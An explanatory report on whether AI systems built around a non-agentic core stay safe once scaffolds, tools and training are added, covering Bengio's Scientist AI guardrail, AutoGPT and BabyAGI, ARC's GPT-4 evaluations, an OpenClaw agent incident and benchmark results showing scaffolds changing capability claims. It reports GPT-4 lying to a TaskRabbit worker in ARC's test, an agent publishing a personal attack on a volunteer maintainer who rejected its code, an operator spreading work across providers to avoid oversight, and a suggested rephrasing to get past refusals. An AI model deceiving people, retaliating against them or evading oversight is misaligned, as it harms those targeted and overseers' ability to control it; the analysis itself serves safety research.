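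Finally, a scaffold controls which answers the system releases, using the Predictor itself as a guardrail. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer when the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the odds of harm are 1 to 1,000 without an answer and 1 to 100 with one. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so the guardrail would withhold the answer at a threshold of 2 and release it at 3.

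Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if the probability that releasing its answers from behind this guardrail would cause a specified harm is above a set threshold. To get past the guardrail, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor, assuming that dangerous ones are rare among all possible Predictors and that training does not push towards them. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described the share of predictors that are agentic as exponentially small.

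Suppose, as a simplification, that a disaster requires 12 underestimates, each with a one in ten chance of occurring by accident. The chance that all 12 occur together is one in a trillion if they are independent, but one in ten if a single fault in training produces them all. The proof therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing in training makes such errors occur together.

The guarantee does not cover some shared errors. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by what the data and starting assumptions support, so a hazard that the data do not reveal can pass the guardrail even if the Predictor works perfectly. They also give requirements for contextualization but no finished method for carrying it out.

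Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to one component, the Predictor, judged as if it were behind its guardrail. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result more broadly, as a formal safety case for the "Scientist AI", a name that also covers the scaffold. The argument excludes deliberate misuse by people, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agent. Any agency the system needs is supposed to come from explicit scaffold code, which people can audit and the Predictor can check.

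In one intended use, the Predictor estimates the harm of each action that another AI proposes. That AI is still an agent, so the combined system already includes one. How much safety the Predictor adds depends on how good its estimates are and whether it receives every action in time to block it.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more pessimistic and expects the same kinds of alignment failure as in agentic AI. It also doubts that an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design partly answers this by allowing its Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as it does not choose answers because of those effects. The sandals example is still a problem, because either forecast could come true once the owner has read it. Accuracy alone does not determine which forecast to give, so the designers would have to specify what the forecast assumes,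 perhaps that nobody will read it.

### From the core to the whole system

The reasoning behind these proposals, when used to defend a deployed system, can be set out in six steps. The "core" is whichever part the proposal calls non-agentic.

1. A system deceives its operators or resists being switched off of its own accord only if it has a goal that extends beyond its current answer.
2. The core has no such goal.
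3. Therefore the core will not deceive or resist of its own accord.
4. People deploy the core together with a scaffold, tools and instructions.
5. These additions do not give the system such a goal, or else something reliably blocks the actions that would serve it.
6. Therefore the deployed system will not deceive or resist of its own accord.

Step 6 moves from a claim about the component to a claim about the whole, and only premise 5 justifies that move. Without premise 5, the argument resembles inferring that a wall must be light because each of its bricks is. The cart's loop, for example, pursues a target even though no single call to its model does.

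Karnofsky can defend premise 5 by pointing to the user, who supplies the goal and decides whether to act. Drexler's work suggests checking the premise separately for each combination of services. Bengio and colleagues rely on the premise's second half, the guardrail. The simulators view provides no support for premise 5, because on that view the prompt will bring in characters with goals.

Even where these arguments hold, they don't show that the system is safe. The slide deck *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* lists intention and capability as the two conditions for causing harm. Those conditions fit deliberate harm, but a shop's AI assistant that misquotes the returns policy can cost a customer 80 euros without intending anything.

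### When the parts stay separate

A core without lasting goals is useful even if premise 5 sometimes fails, because whatever persists from one use to the next must then be in the parts around the core: the written instructions, the memory file, the list of permissions and the rule that ends the loop. People can read and limit these parts. For example, an engineer can check a forty-line loop in an afternoon. Goals inside the core would be harder to check, because nobody can read them directly off billions of parameters.

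*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats goal persistence, the tendency to keep pursuing a goal by changing strategy when obstacles arise, as one dimension of agency, separate from intelligence. In the shop's mailbox, the loop supplies much of that persistence. If the programmers limit the loop to five calls per email, the system stops pursuing a refund after the fifth. The same limit would be less effective if the model had a hidden goal of its own, because the model could resume pursuing it with the next email or leave notes in the memory file to advance it. Controls on the rest of the system are therefore more effective when the core really is non-agentic.

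Everyday life has many arrangements in which different parties supply the goal, the plan and the action.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the goal? | Who makes the plan? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using a route planner | Driver | Route planner | Driver |
| Patient following a doctor's treatment plan at home | Patient | Doctor | Patient |
| Web designer working to a client's brief | Client | Designer | Designer |
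| Doctor treating an unconscious patient according to her known wishes | Patient | Doctor | Doctor |
| The shop's mailbox loop | Manager, through the prompt | Model | Scaffold and refund tool |

The separation works well in the first two rows, where the party that supplies the goal also acts and can reject a bad plan. In the last three rows, nobody with a stake in the goal has to approve each step. Patients and clients depend on professional duties, contracts and the law to keep the other party's interests out of the plan. The mailbox has only the controls its programmers built.

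A planner need not share the goal it plans for. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal. A planner may also have harmless biases, such as never suggesting anything illegal. The worrying case is a planner whose plans secretly serve a different goal. Training might produce one by accident, or a developer might build one on purpose, and in either case reading the scaffold would not reveal it. The defence of the core therefore depends on premise 2, which is why Bengio and colleagues concentrate on how training could give a predictor goals.

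The main reply is that users and competitors will add the missing parts anyway, as hobbyists did when they built AutoGPT and BabyAGI around existing language models. Users and competitors may not inspect what they add. A guardrail that withholds answers drives customers away, and a limit of five calls leaves some complaints unsettled, so a competitor can gain by dropping both. The slides on the Scientist AI call for governance as well as technology, on the grounds that some "misguided, greedy, competing" people are enough to cause a disaster.

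This reply is consistent with the claim about the core, but it makes the safety of the whole system depend on who controls access to the core. A developer that runs the Predictor on its own computers can refuse any request that bypasses the guardrail. If the developer publishes the Predictor's parameters, anyone can run it without a guardrail.

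## What did AutoGPT and BabyAGI show about tool-level safety claims?

A tool-level safety claim holds that an AI is safe because it only answers questions and leaves action to people. An early public test of such claims came after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI did not release the model's parameters, but it sold access through a chat window and through an application programming interface (API), which let other people's programs send text to the model and receive its output. Within about two weeks, outsiders had put the model in a loop and given it goals, although they could not change its parameters.

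On 28 March 2023, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, shared a prototype that a friend nicknamed BabyAGI. The name refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the program was not an AGI. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Silicon Valley was talking about both programs by mid-April, when *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) described them in Fortune. Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, on 21 April, according to Sequoia Capital.

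Nakajima got the idea for BabyAGI from people who were using ChatGPT as a startup co-founder and doing whatever it suggested. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalled wondering whether he could "just remove the person from that equation". The founders and the chatbot had already been pursuing a goal together, with the founders carrying out the actions. Gwern had predicted that firms would remove the human to save time, but Nakajima did it as a weekend project.

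### Inside the two loops

BabyAGI was 105 lines of code that repeatedly sent the model three kinds of prompt. The user typed in an objective, such as starting a mobile health company, and a first task.

| Step | What ordinary code did | What the language model did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task | Took the first item off the list | Nothing |
| Execute it | Put the objective, the task and related earlier results into a prompt | Wrote a result |
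| Remember | Saved the result in a database that can find texts with similar meanings | Nothing |
| Add tasks | Put the objective, the latest result and the current list into a prompt | Wrote new tasks |
| Reprioritise | Sent off the list, then stored the reordered version | Put the tasks in order |
| Repeat | Went back to the top, with no rule for stopping | Nothing |

GPT-4 supplied all the judgement but kept nothing from one call to the next, so the code had to provide all the persistence by inserting the objective into every prompt.

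Kahn reported that Nakajima's original version did not carry out its own plans. Given the health company, it produced text about business models, fundraising and competitors. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to a later copy of the program, warns that without tools it makes a task list but gets no concrete results. The original is a borderline case under the working definition of an agent because it revised its plan after every step, but only in response to text that the same model had just written. If a task was to phone five hospitals, the model could write that the calls had gone well, and the program would move on to the next task. The cart whose scaffold kept sending the same old position had a similar problem.

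Auto-GPT did receive information from outside. The model wrote a thought and named an action, such as a web search, then the code ran the search and put the output into the next prompt for the model to choose again. According to LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, Auto-GPT chose one step at a time, whereas BabyAGI planned a sequence of tasks, did the first and then planned again. Auto-GPT's runs were too long to fit every past step into a prompt, so the code stored the steps and searched for the relevant ones. LangChain's staff had noticed that agents choosing one step at a time sometimes strayed from the objective after a few steps, and they suspected that a written list helped. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that how well the system kept to its goal depended partly on how its developers had arranged the code.

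People were already drawing the boundary in different places. LangChain, whose software many developers used to build such programs, called the language model the "agent" and gave the loop a separate name, the "AgentExecutor". Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, described its program *Auto-GPT* as GPT-4 running "fully autonomously". Both descriptions attribute to the model something it could do only inside the loop.

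### What OpenAI had already tested

OpenAI knew before releasing GPT-4 that the model could be the core of an agent. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, defines "agentic" systems by abilities such as long-term planning and accomplishing goals that nobody had fully specified, and notes that the word does not imply sentience. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, early access to test whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help.

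ARC built its own loop, a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then looked at whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found the system ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

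ARC got that result using only early versions of the model, which it could not fine-tune. The version OpenAI released could take in longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and limits in both areas had held the early versions back. The card states that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune and test the final version. Its opening summary nevertheless reports that "the current model" is probably not yet capable of autonomous replication. A reader who stopped there would mistake a preliminary result about earlier versions in one simple loop for a finding about the released GPT-4.

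One of ARC's examples is relevant to the argument that a system without goals has no reason to deceive. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal this and should invent an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. ARC had supplied the goal, so the exchange shows that a model can write a lie to serve a goal that comes entirely from outside it, though a single example can't show how often this would happen.

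In a separate test, an outside expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers. With these tools, GPT-4 started from a leukaemia drug and found similar compounds for sale. OpenAI concluded that testers should examine powerful AI systems in the setting where people will use them, together with other tools and organisations. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI therefore contradicted the popular picture of GPT-4 as a chatbot more than they contradicted anything in OpenAI's report.

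*Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, a later paper by ARC's evaluators, recommends that anyone judging the risks of a planned model consider the most powerful language model agents (LMAs) that people might build from it, allowing for better scaffolds and fine-tuning.

### Easy to build, hard to make useful

In *On AutoGPT*, published in April 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that models like GPT-4 have no goals in their base configuration and that code wrapped around them turns them into agents. On this account, the statement that GPT-4 is not an agent remained true after AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared, because neither changed the model, but it had become a poor guide to the systems people would encounter on the internet.

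BabyAGI showed that turning a chatbot into an agent is not hard. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd estimates that it took about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing all the code. Its creator, Nakajima, is an investor who has never been a professional developer. He needed an OpenAI account but no knowledge of the model's internals. Mowshowitz joked that humanity had been asked to refrain from turning the model into an agent and that it "didn't go great". Any safety plan that relied on people leaving the model as it was had to account for how easily they could build on it.

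In April 2023 there was little sign that the resulting programs were dangerous. Mowshowitz wrote that Auto-GPT had accomplished "absolutely nothing", although he then allowed that some users found it faster than a chat window for market research. The program strayed from its task, repeated steps and left work unfinished. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* likewise found that the general-purpose agents of the time could do little beyond making lists. Kahn was more favourable, reporting that people had posted videos of the programs looking for sales leads and that several had used versions to write, test and debug software. But enthusiasts choose which runs to film, so the videos are weak evidence of how often the programs worked.

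Some of the trouble comes from errors compounding over many steps. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 82%. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better, but the example shows how a better model can make a useless loop useful without anyone changing the code.

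One user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. Herd found its plans frightening to read but judged it too stupid to get very far. ChaosGPT had a goal, a loop and tools, so nobody could call it safe because it was not an agent. It was harmless because it was incompetent. That is a legitimate reason for reassurance, but it weakens with every improvement in the model, whereas the argument that a model is safe because it has no goals was supposed to hold however capable the model became.

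Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, thought the most immediate risk was a large bill, since the user pays OpenAI for every call and the loop keeps making calls. He also thought these agents were potentially much more powerful than language models alone, and could imagine cases where people would struggle to control them.

Mowshowitz welcomed the clumsy agents because he feared an "agent overhang", in which people go years without turning models into agents and then suddenly run a very capable one in a loop. If people were going to build agents anyway, he preferred that they start with weak models, so that failures would serve as warnings. This works only if people heed the warnings, and he predicted that developers who found alarming behaviour in later models would add some safeguards, shift their standards for what counted as alarming, and release the models anyway.

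Mowshowitz also discussed an objection from the writer Sarah Constantin, who did not consider programs like Auto-GPT the worrying kind of agent. She thought a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stay the same when its way of describing the world changes, and she did not expect either in the 2020s. He replied that better wrapping code could probably keep goals about as stable as humans keep theirs, and that there was too much money in working agents for people to stop trying to build them.

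### From the scaffold into the weights

Progress was slower than the excitement of April 2023 suggested. Herd had expected an internet full of such bots within a year, and later gave two main reasons why it took longer. Agents that could not see images had trouble with web pages, whose code is often messy. Models were also worse than he had expected at reasoning step by step, because people seldom write down all the steps of their thinking, so the training text contained few good examples. Their reasoning improved only with specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model R1.

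OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on text and on people's ratings of its answers. To train a model as an agent, developers also put it in a loop with tools while it is still learning. The model attempts a long task, such as repairing a faulty program, by requesting operations and reading the results. An automatic check then scores the outcome, for example by running the repaired program's tests. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. Over many tasks, the model gets better at breaking a job into parts, checking its work and trying another approach when one fails.

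BabyAGI needed separate prompts to get each of these from the model. If the shoe shop's programmers had built their mailbox agent in 2023, they might have needed one prompt to list the steps, another to reorder them and a third to ask whether the complaint was settled. With a model trained for this work, much of the planning is in the weights, so a simple loop that runs each requested operation and returns the output can be enough. The code still has to call the model, hold the passwords and store whatever must last beyond a session.

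Newer models have the skill of pursuing a task over many steps in their parameters, which makes "the model alone is a tool" harder to maintain, even if it still holds for a single call. In 2023, the claim was also reassuring because the system's persistence came from a short program that anyone could read and delete. An engineer can still delete the loop around a newer model, but anyone can then make it a capable agent again with ten lines of code.

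The phrase is even harder to defend if the boundary includes the training process, as Kenton and colleagues often recommend. Training on ratings adjusted GPT-4 according to its effects on raters, and training with tools adjusts a model according to its effects on files, websites and programs.

Some researchers wanted to go further from the start. In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz quotes with dismay a proposal to equip language models with "agency and intrinsic motivation". Training for long tasks does not by itself give a model its own goals, and Herd came to see a safety benefit in language model agents because developers train the underlying models to follow instructions as people intend them. But a model that is good at carrying out instructions over hundreds of steps is a different component from one that is good at answering questions, so a safety argument written for the question-answering model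 does not automatically apply to it.

### OpenClaw and the attack on a volunteer

In early 2026, OpenClaw brought agents to people who had never programmed. It is open-source software that runs an agent on whichever models the user chooses and takes instructions through a messaging app. Earlier frameworks required users to write code, as UNU's *The lobster in the machine* points out, whereas anyone able to type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. A text file called SOUL.md sets the agent's personality. The default version includes the sentence "You're not a chatbot," and the agent can rewrite the file.

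In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop who can show that they understand any new code, he explains in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from. On 11 February the agent's blog carried a 1,100-word attack on him as a prejudiced gatekeeper, and the agent's account posted the link under the rejected code. The blog later carried an apology.

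The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own schedule, and had answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, puts the probability at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His activity records show the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but the records would not show a short private message from the operator. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this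 unprompted, and noted that prompting one to do it would be trivial. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, treat the most likely explanation as settled when they write that the agent acted "independently".

ChaosGPT achieved nothing when a user told it to destroy humanity. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, MJ Rathbun's operator asked for bug fixes and the agent published a personal attack on a stranger. Auto-GPT already had a goal, memory and access to the web. MJ Rathbun, in 2026, could also research a person, write a persuasive article about him and publish it through its own accounts, and its runs started automatically on a schedule. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

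The instructions were mild compared with ChaosGPT's. The agent's version of SOUL.md called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. It contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added, so the agent may have written them itself. Anyone can read instructions written in plain English, but this helps only if someone reads them. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

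BabyAGI's users could at least say which company's model they were calling. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no company would see everything the agent was doing. The models could be replaced, while the files, accounts and schedule lasted from one session to the next. Shambaugh writes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to produce such an attack when people ask for one on their websites. One of his readers replied that nobody would phrase the request that way, and that asking for an emotional response to discrimination might work. A provider that saw only that request could truthfully say that its model had only answered a question.

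## How soon do scaffolds and later training outdate a claim about a model?

Testing a language model requires choosing a prompt, some tools, a limit on how long the model may work and a way to carry results from one call to the next, so no test measures the model alone. Suppose the shoe shop's programmers test whether their model can find orders when customers have mistyped the order numbers. They give it 50 such emails and a tool that looks up exact order numbers, and it finds none of the orders. A colleague then adds a search by name and date, and the same model finds 45. The programmers ran the first test correctly, but it did not show that the model cannot find mistyped orders.

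Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. A failed test shows how the model did with the elicitation it received, but the claim "this model cannot do X" covers every setup that anyone might build. A test tries only one or a few setups, so it gives only a lower bound on the model's best score across all of them. To support a claim that the model cannot do X, the tester has to specify a set of setups (every scaffold that one engineer could build in a month, say) and give a reason to think that the model would fail at X even with the best of them.

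### What an enhancement is worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on post-training enhancements, which are improvements that developers or users make after the main training run. It gives rough estimates of how much these enhancements improve a model and sorts them into five kinds. AutoGPT is one of its examples.

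| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: a model learns to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the prompt encourages the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
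| Scaffolding | LATS: a program explores a tree of possible actions and uses past failures to guide the search | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | Verification: a fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

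Ten points on a maths test may mean more or less than ten points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into compute, the amount of computation that goes into training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
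4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model's test score rises by 10 points each time developers multiply training compute by ten, and a scaffold adds 7 points. Without the scaffold, the model would need 10^(7/10), or about 5, times the compute to gain those 7 points, so the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is about 5. A compute-equivalent gain of 20 would correspond to about 13 points. The compute-equivalent gain also depends on the test. If the score rose by only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 7 points would require 10^(7/5), or about 25, times the compute.

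Most of the enhancements in the review improved performance as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for training GPT-4, which would make those shares $500,000 and $5,000. Far more organisations can afford the enhancement than the original training. A legal test based on compute, such as the EU's for modified models, will miss most changes that use so little of it.

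These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other people's papers, so they could often calculate only a minimum. For example, Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is at least 20. The researchers were not highly confident in any single estimate. They also found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in somewhat newer models.

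The measure also fails for many of the enhancements that matter most to arguments about agency. Without a scaffold, a language model cannot even attempt to run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft, so there is no C′ to put into the calculation.

### One set of puzzles, two setups

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, show how quickly claims about models go out of date. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score for a level is the number of actions a typical successful human needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared, so an AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). At launch, the official setup gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

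| Model | Same minimal setup for every company | Setup with OpenAI's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four models, March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction,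 which summarises old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The log of past moves did a similar job in the cart example.

ARC Prize dates its entry for GPT-5.6 to 9 July, and OpenAI published the higher score on 29 July. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play these games therefore lasted 20 days, and overturning it required no retraining. The claim was arguably out of date from the start, because OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

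ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both kinds of result for the next model, at six levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's settings, which let the model keep its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level. In the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at the highest level and 17.5% at the level called "low". A tester who ran only the standard setup on low would have reported 17.5% for a model that scores 98% on the same games at that level with OpenAI's settings. The figures of 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra come from an ARC Prize announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

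OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher numbers. ARC Prize defended its setup in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that leaving out each company's special settings keeps the comparison fair and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under minimal conditions. That is a sensible way to compare models, but someone who wants to know what people will be able to do with Astra needs the higher score, since OpenAI offers the settings to any paying developer. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

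OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the 99.9% to Astra without mentioning the setup in the same sentence, while The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, credits the setup. The score depended on both. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, even though it was tested on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played. Astra reached only 62.7% without the settings. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would therefore mix the effect of the model with that of the settings, although ARC Prize's results table lists both models in a single column.

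Even the minimal setup does not test the trained parameters alone. ARC Prize sends its prompts to a company's servers and receives only the responses, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that a model could be using tools behind that interface. The paper predicts that good ideas from outside scaffolds will move behind it over time, as chain-of-thought prompting did when it was built into OpenAI's o1. A later score "without a scaffold" may therefore include a scaffold that the company runs on its own servers.

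Under Sun and colleagues' definition, later training produces a different model, so it cannot falsify a claim about the old one. But the new model may have almost the same name. In ARC Prize's table, the September version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version from five weeks later, with "1017" added to its name, scored 5.81%. A claim about "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" therefore needs to specify the version number as well as the setup.

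### Holding the model fixed

ARC-AGI-3 is one unusual benchmark, and changing two memory settings alters only a small part of the scaffold. Several other studies have kept the model the same and replaced the whole scaffold.

The largest set of comparisons comes from SWE-bench, in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looks at models entered on its public leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. When the scaffold stayed the same and the model changed, the median gap was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and repaired between 168 and 317 of 500 faults. Different teams submitted the entries at different times, so these are not controlled experiments. A scaffold's name also does not identify a single setup, since three entries that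 paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold of the same name repaired 198, 277 and 314 faults.

*ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 SWE-bench faults. The best scaffold repaired 147 faults, while the five between them repaired 184. Anyone who had tested only the best one would have wrongly listed 37 faults as beyond GPT-4o. Some of those 37 repairs may be due to luck, since using five scaffolds also gave GPT-4o five attempts at each fault.

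A model can get the same score with two scaffolds while succeeding on different tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1%, or 32 tasks out of 39, with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. With each scaffold, the model must therefore have succeeded on six tasks that it failed with the other. Two testers using different scaffolds would have reported the same score, but each would have listed seven failed tasks, with only one in common. The scaffold also affected how the model worked. Its rate of reading results from images was 62% with one of the two scaffolds and 3% with a third, Anthropic's Claude Code.

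Some benchmarks are far more sensitive to the scaffold than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, where values near 1 mean close agreement. It finds 0.852 on the hard version of CORE-Bench and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577. In a small trial on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the setting that selects the scaffold. GPT-4o's rank among three models changed with the scaffold, and its score moved by as much as 0.267. That shift in score is four tasks out of 15, each attempted once, so chance could account for part of it.

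Not every comparison finds a difference. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sceptics had suggested that METR's own general scaffolds were holding models back, because AI companies put so much work into their coding products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this on two models:

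| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | How often the company's scaffold came out ahead when METR resampled the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct: act, read the result, repeat | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe: one copy advises, others propose actions, others rate them | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. METR worried that Claude Code might need a larger token budget (the limit on how much text a run can process), but quadrupling it barely changed the estimate. The company scaffolds were also at some disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR ran them with no human present. For example, GPT-5 often finished a run in Codex by offering the user more help.

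*AgencyBench* (2026) reports the opposite for one of the same models. Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in its maker's software than in the benchmark's general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. Both results can be right, because METR had spent years on its scaffolds, and a company's scaffold improves less on a good general scaffold than on a mediocre one.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

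Some evidence suggests that scaffolds matter less with each generation of models, which would make new scaffolds less likely to outdate claims about a model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. With Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from the same company, METR found no measurable gain from switching to Claude Code. In preliminary measurements, METR also found that Opus 4.5 did better with the simple ReAct loop than with the elaborate Triframe, while GPT-5, a slightly older model, did better with Triframe. BabyAGI's history fits this pattern, since its separate planning prompts became less necessary once developers trained models to plan.

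The comparison is weak, however, because a low-effort setup and a mature general scaffold are very different starting points, and the benchmarks differ too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* treats as an open question whether the effect of scaffolds changes predictably as models improve. On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between the two setups fell from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra already scored 99.9% in the higher-scoring setup, so the gap could only shrink as the lower score rose.

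The kind of scaffold probably matters more than the amount. Strong models seem to gain little from software that tells them how to plan, because they already plan well. They still gain a great deal from software that gives them something they lack, such as a memory of their own reasoning. The shop's model, however intelligent, could not pay a refund without access to the payment service. New planning software is therefore less likely than it was in 2023 to outdate a claim that a model cannot plan a long task, but claims that depend on missing memory, tools or permissions can fail as soon as somebody supplies them.

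### Margins and retesting

A developer who wants to rely on a negative result can leave a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means putting protective measures in place while a model is still some way below the level considered dangerous. Suppose that level is 60 on the test that rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. A model that scores 50 is one tenfold increase away, and a single enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 would add 13 points and take it past 60. A model that scores 30 is a thousandfold increase away. Four enhancements worth 5 times each would take it to about 58 if their effects added up, but developers can't assume they will. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers had combined enhancements successfully, but could not say how much the combinations add in total.

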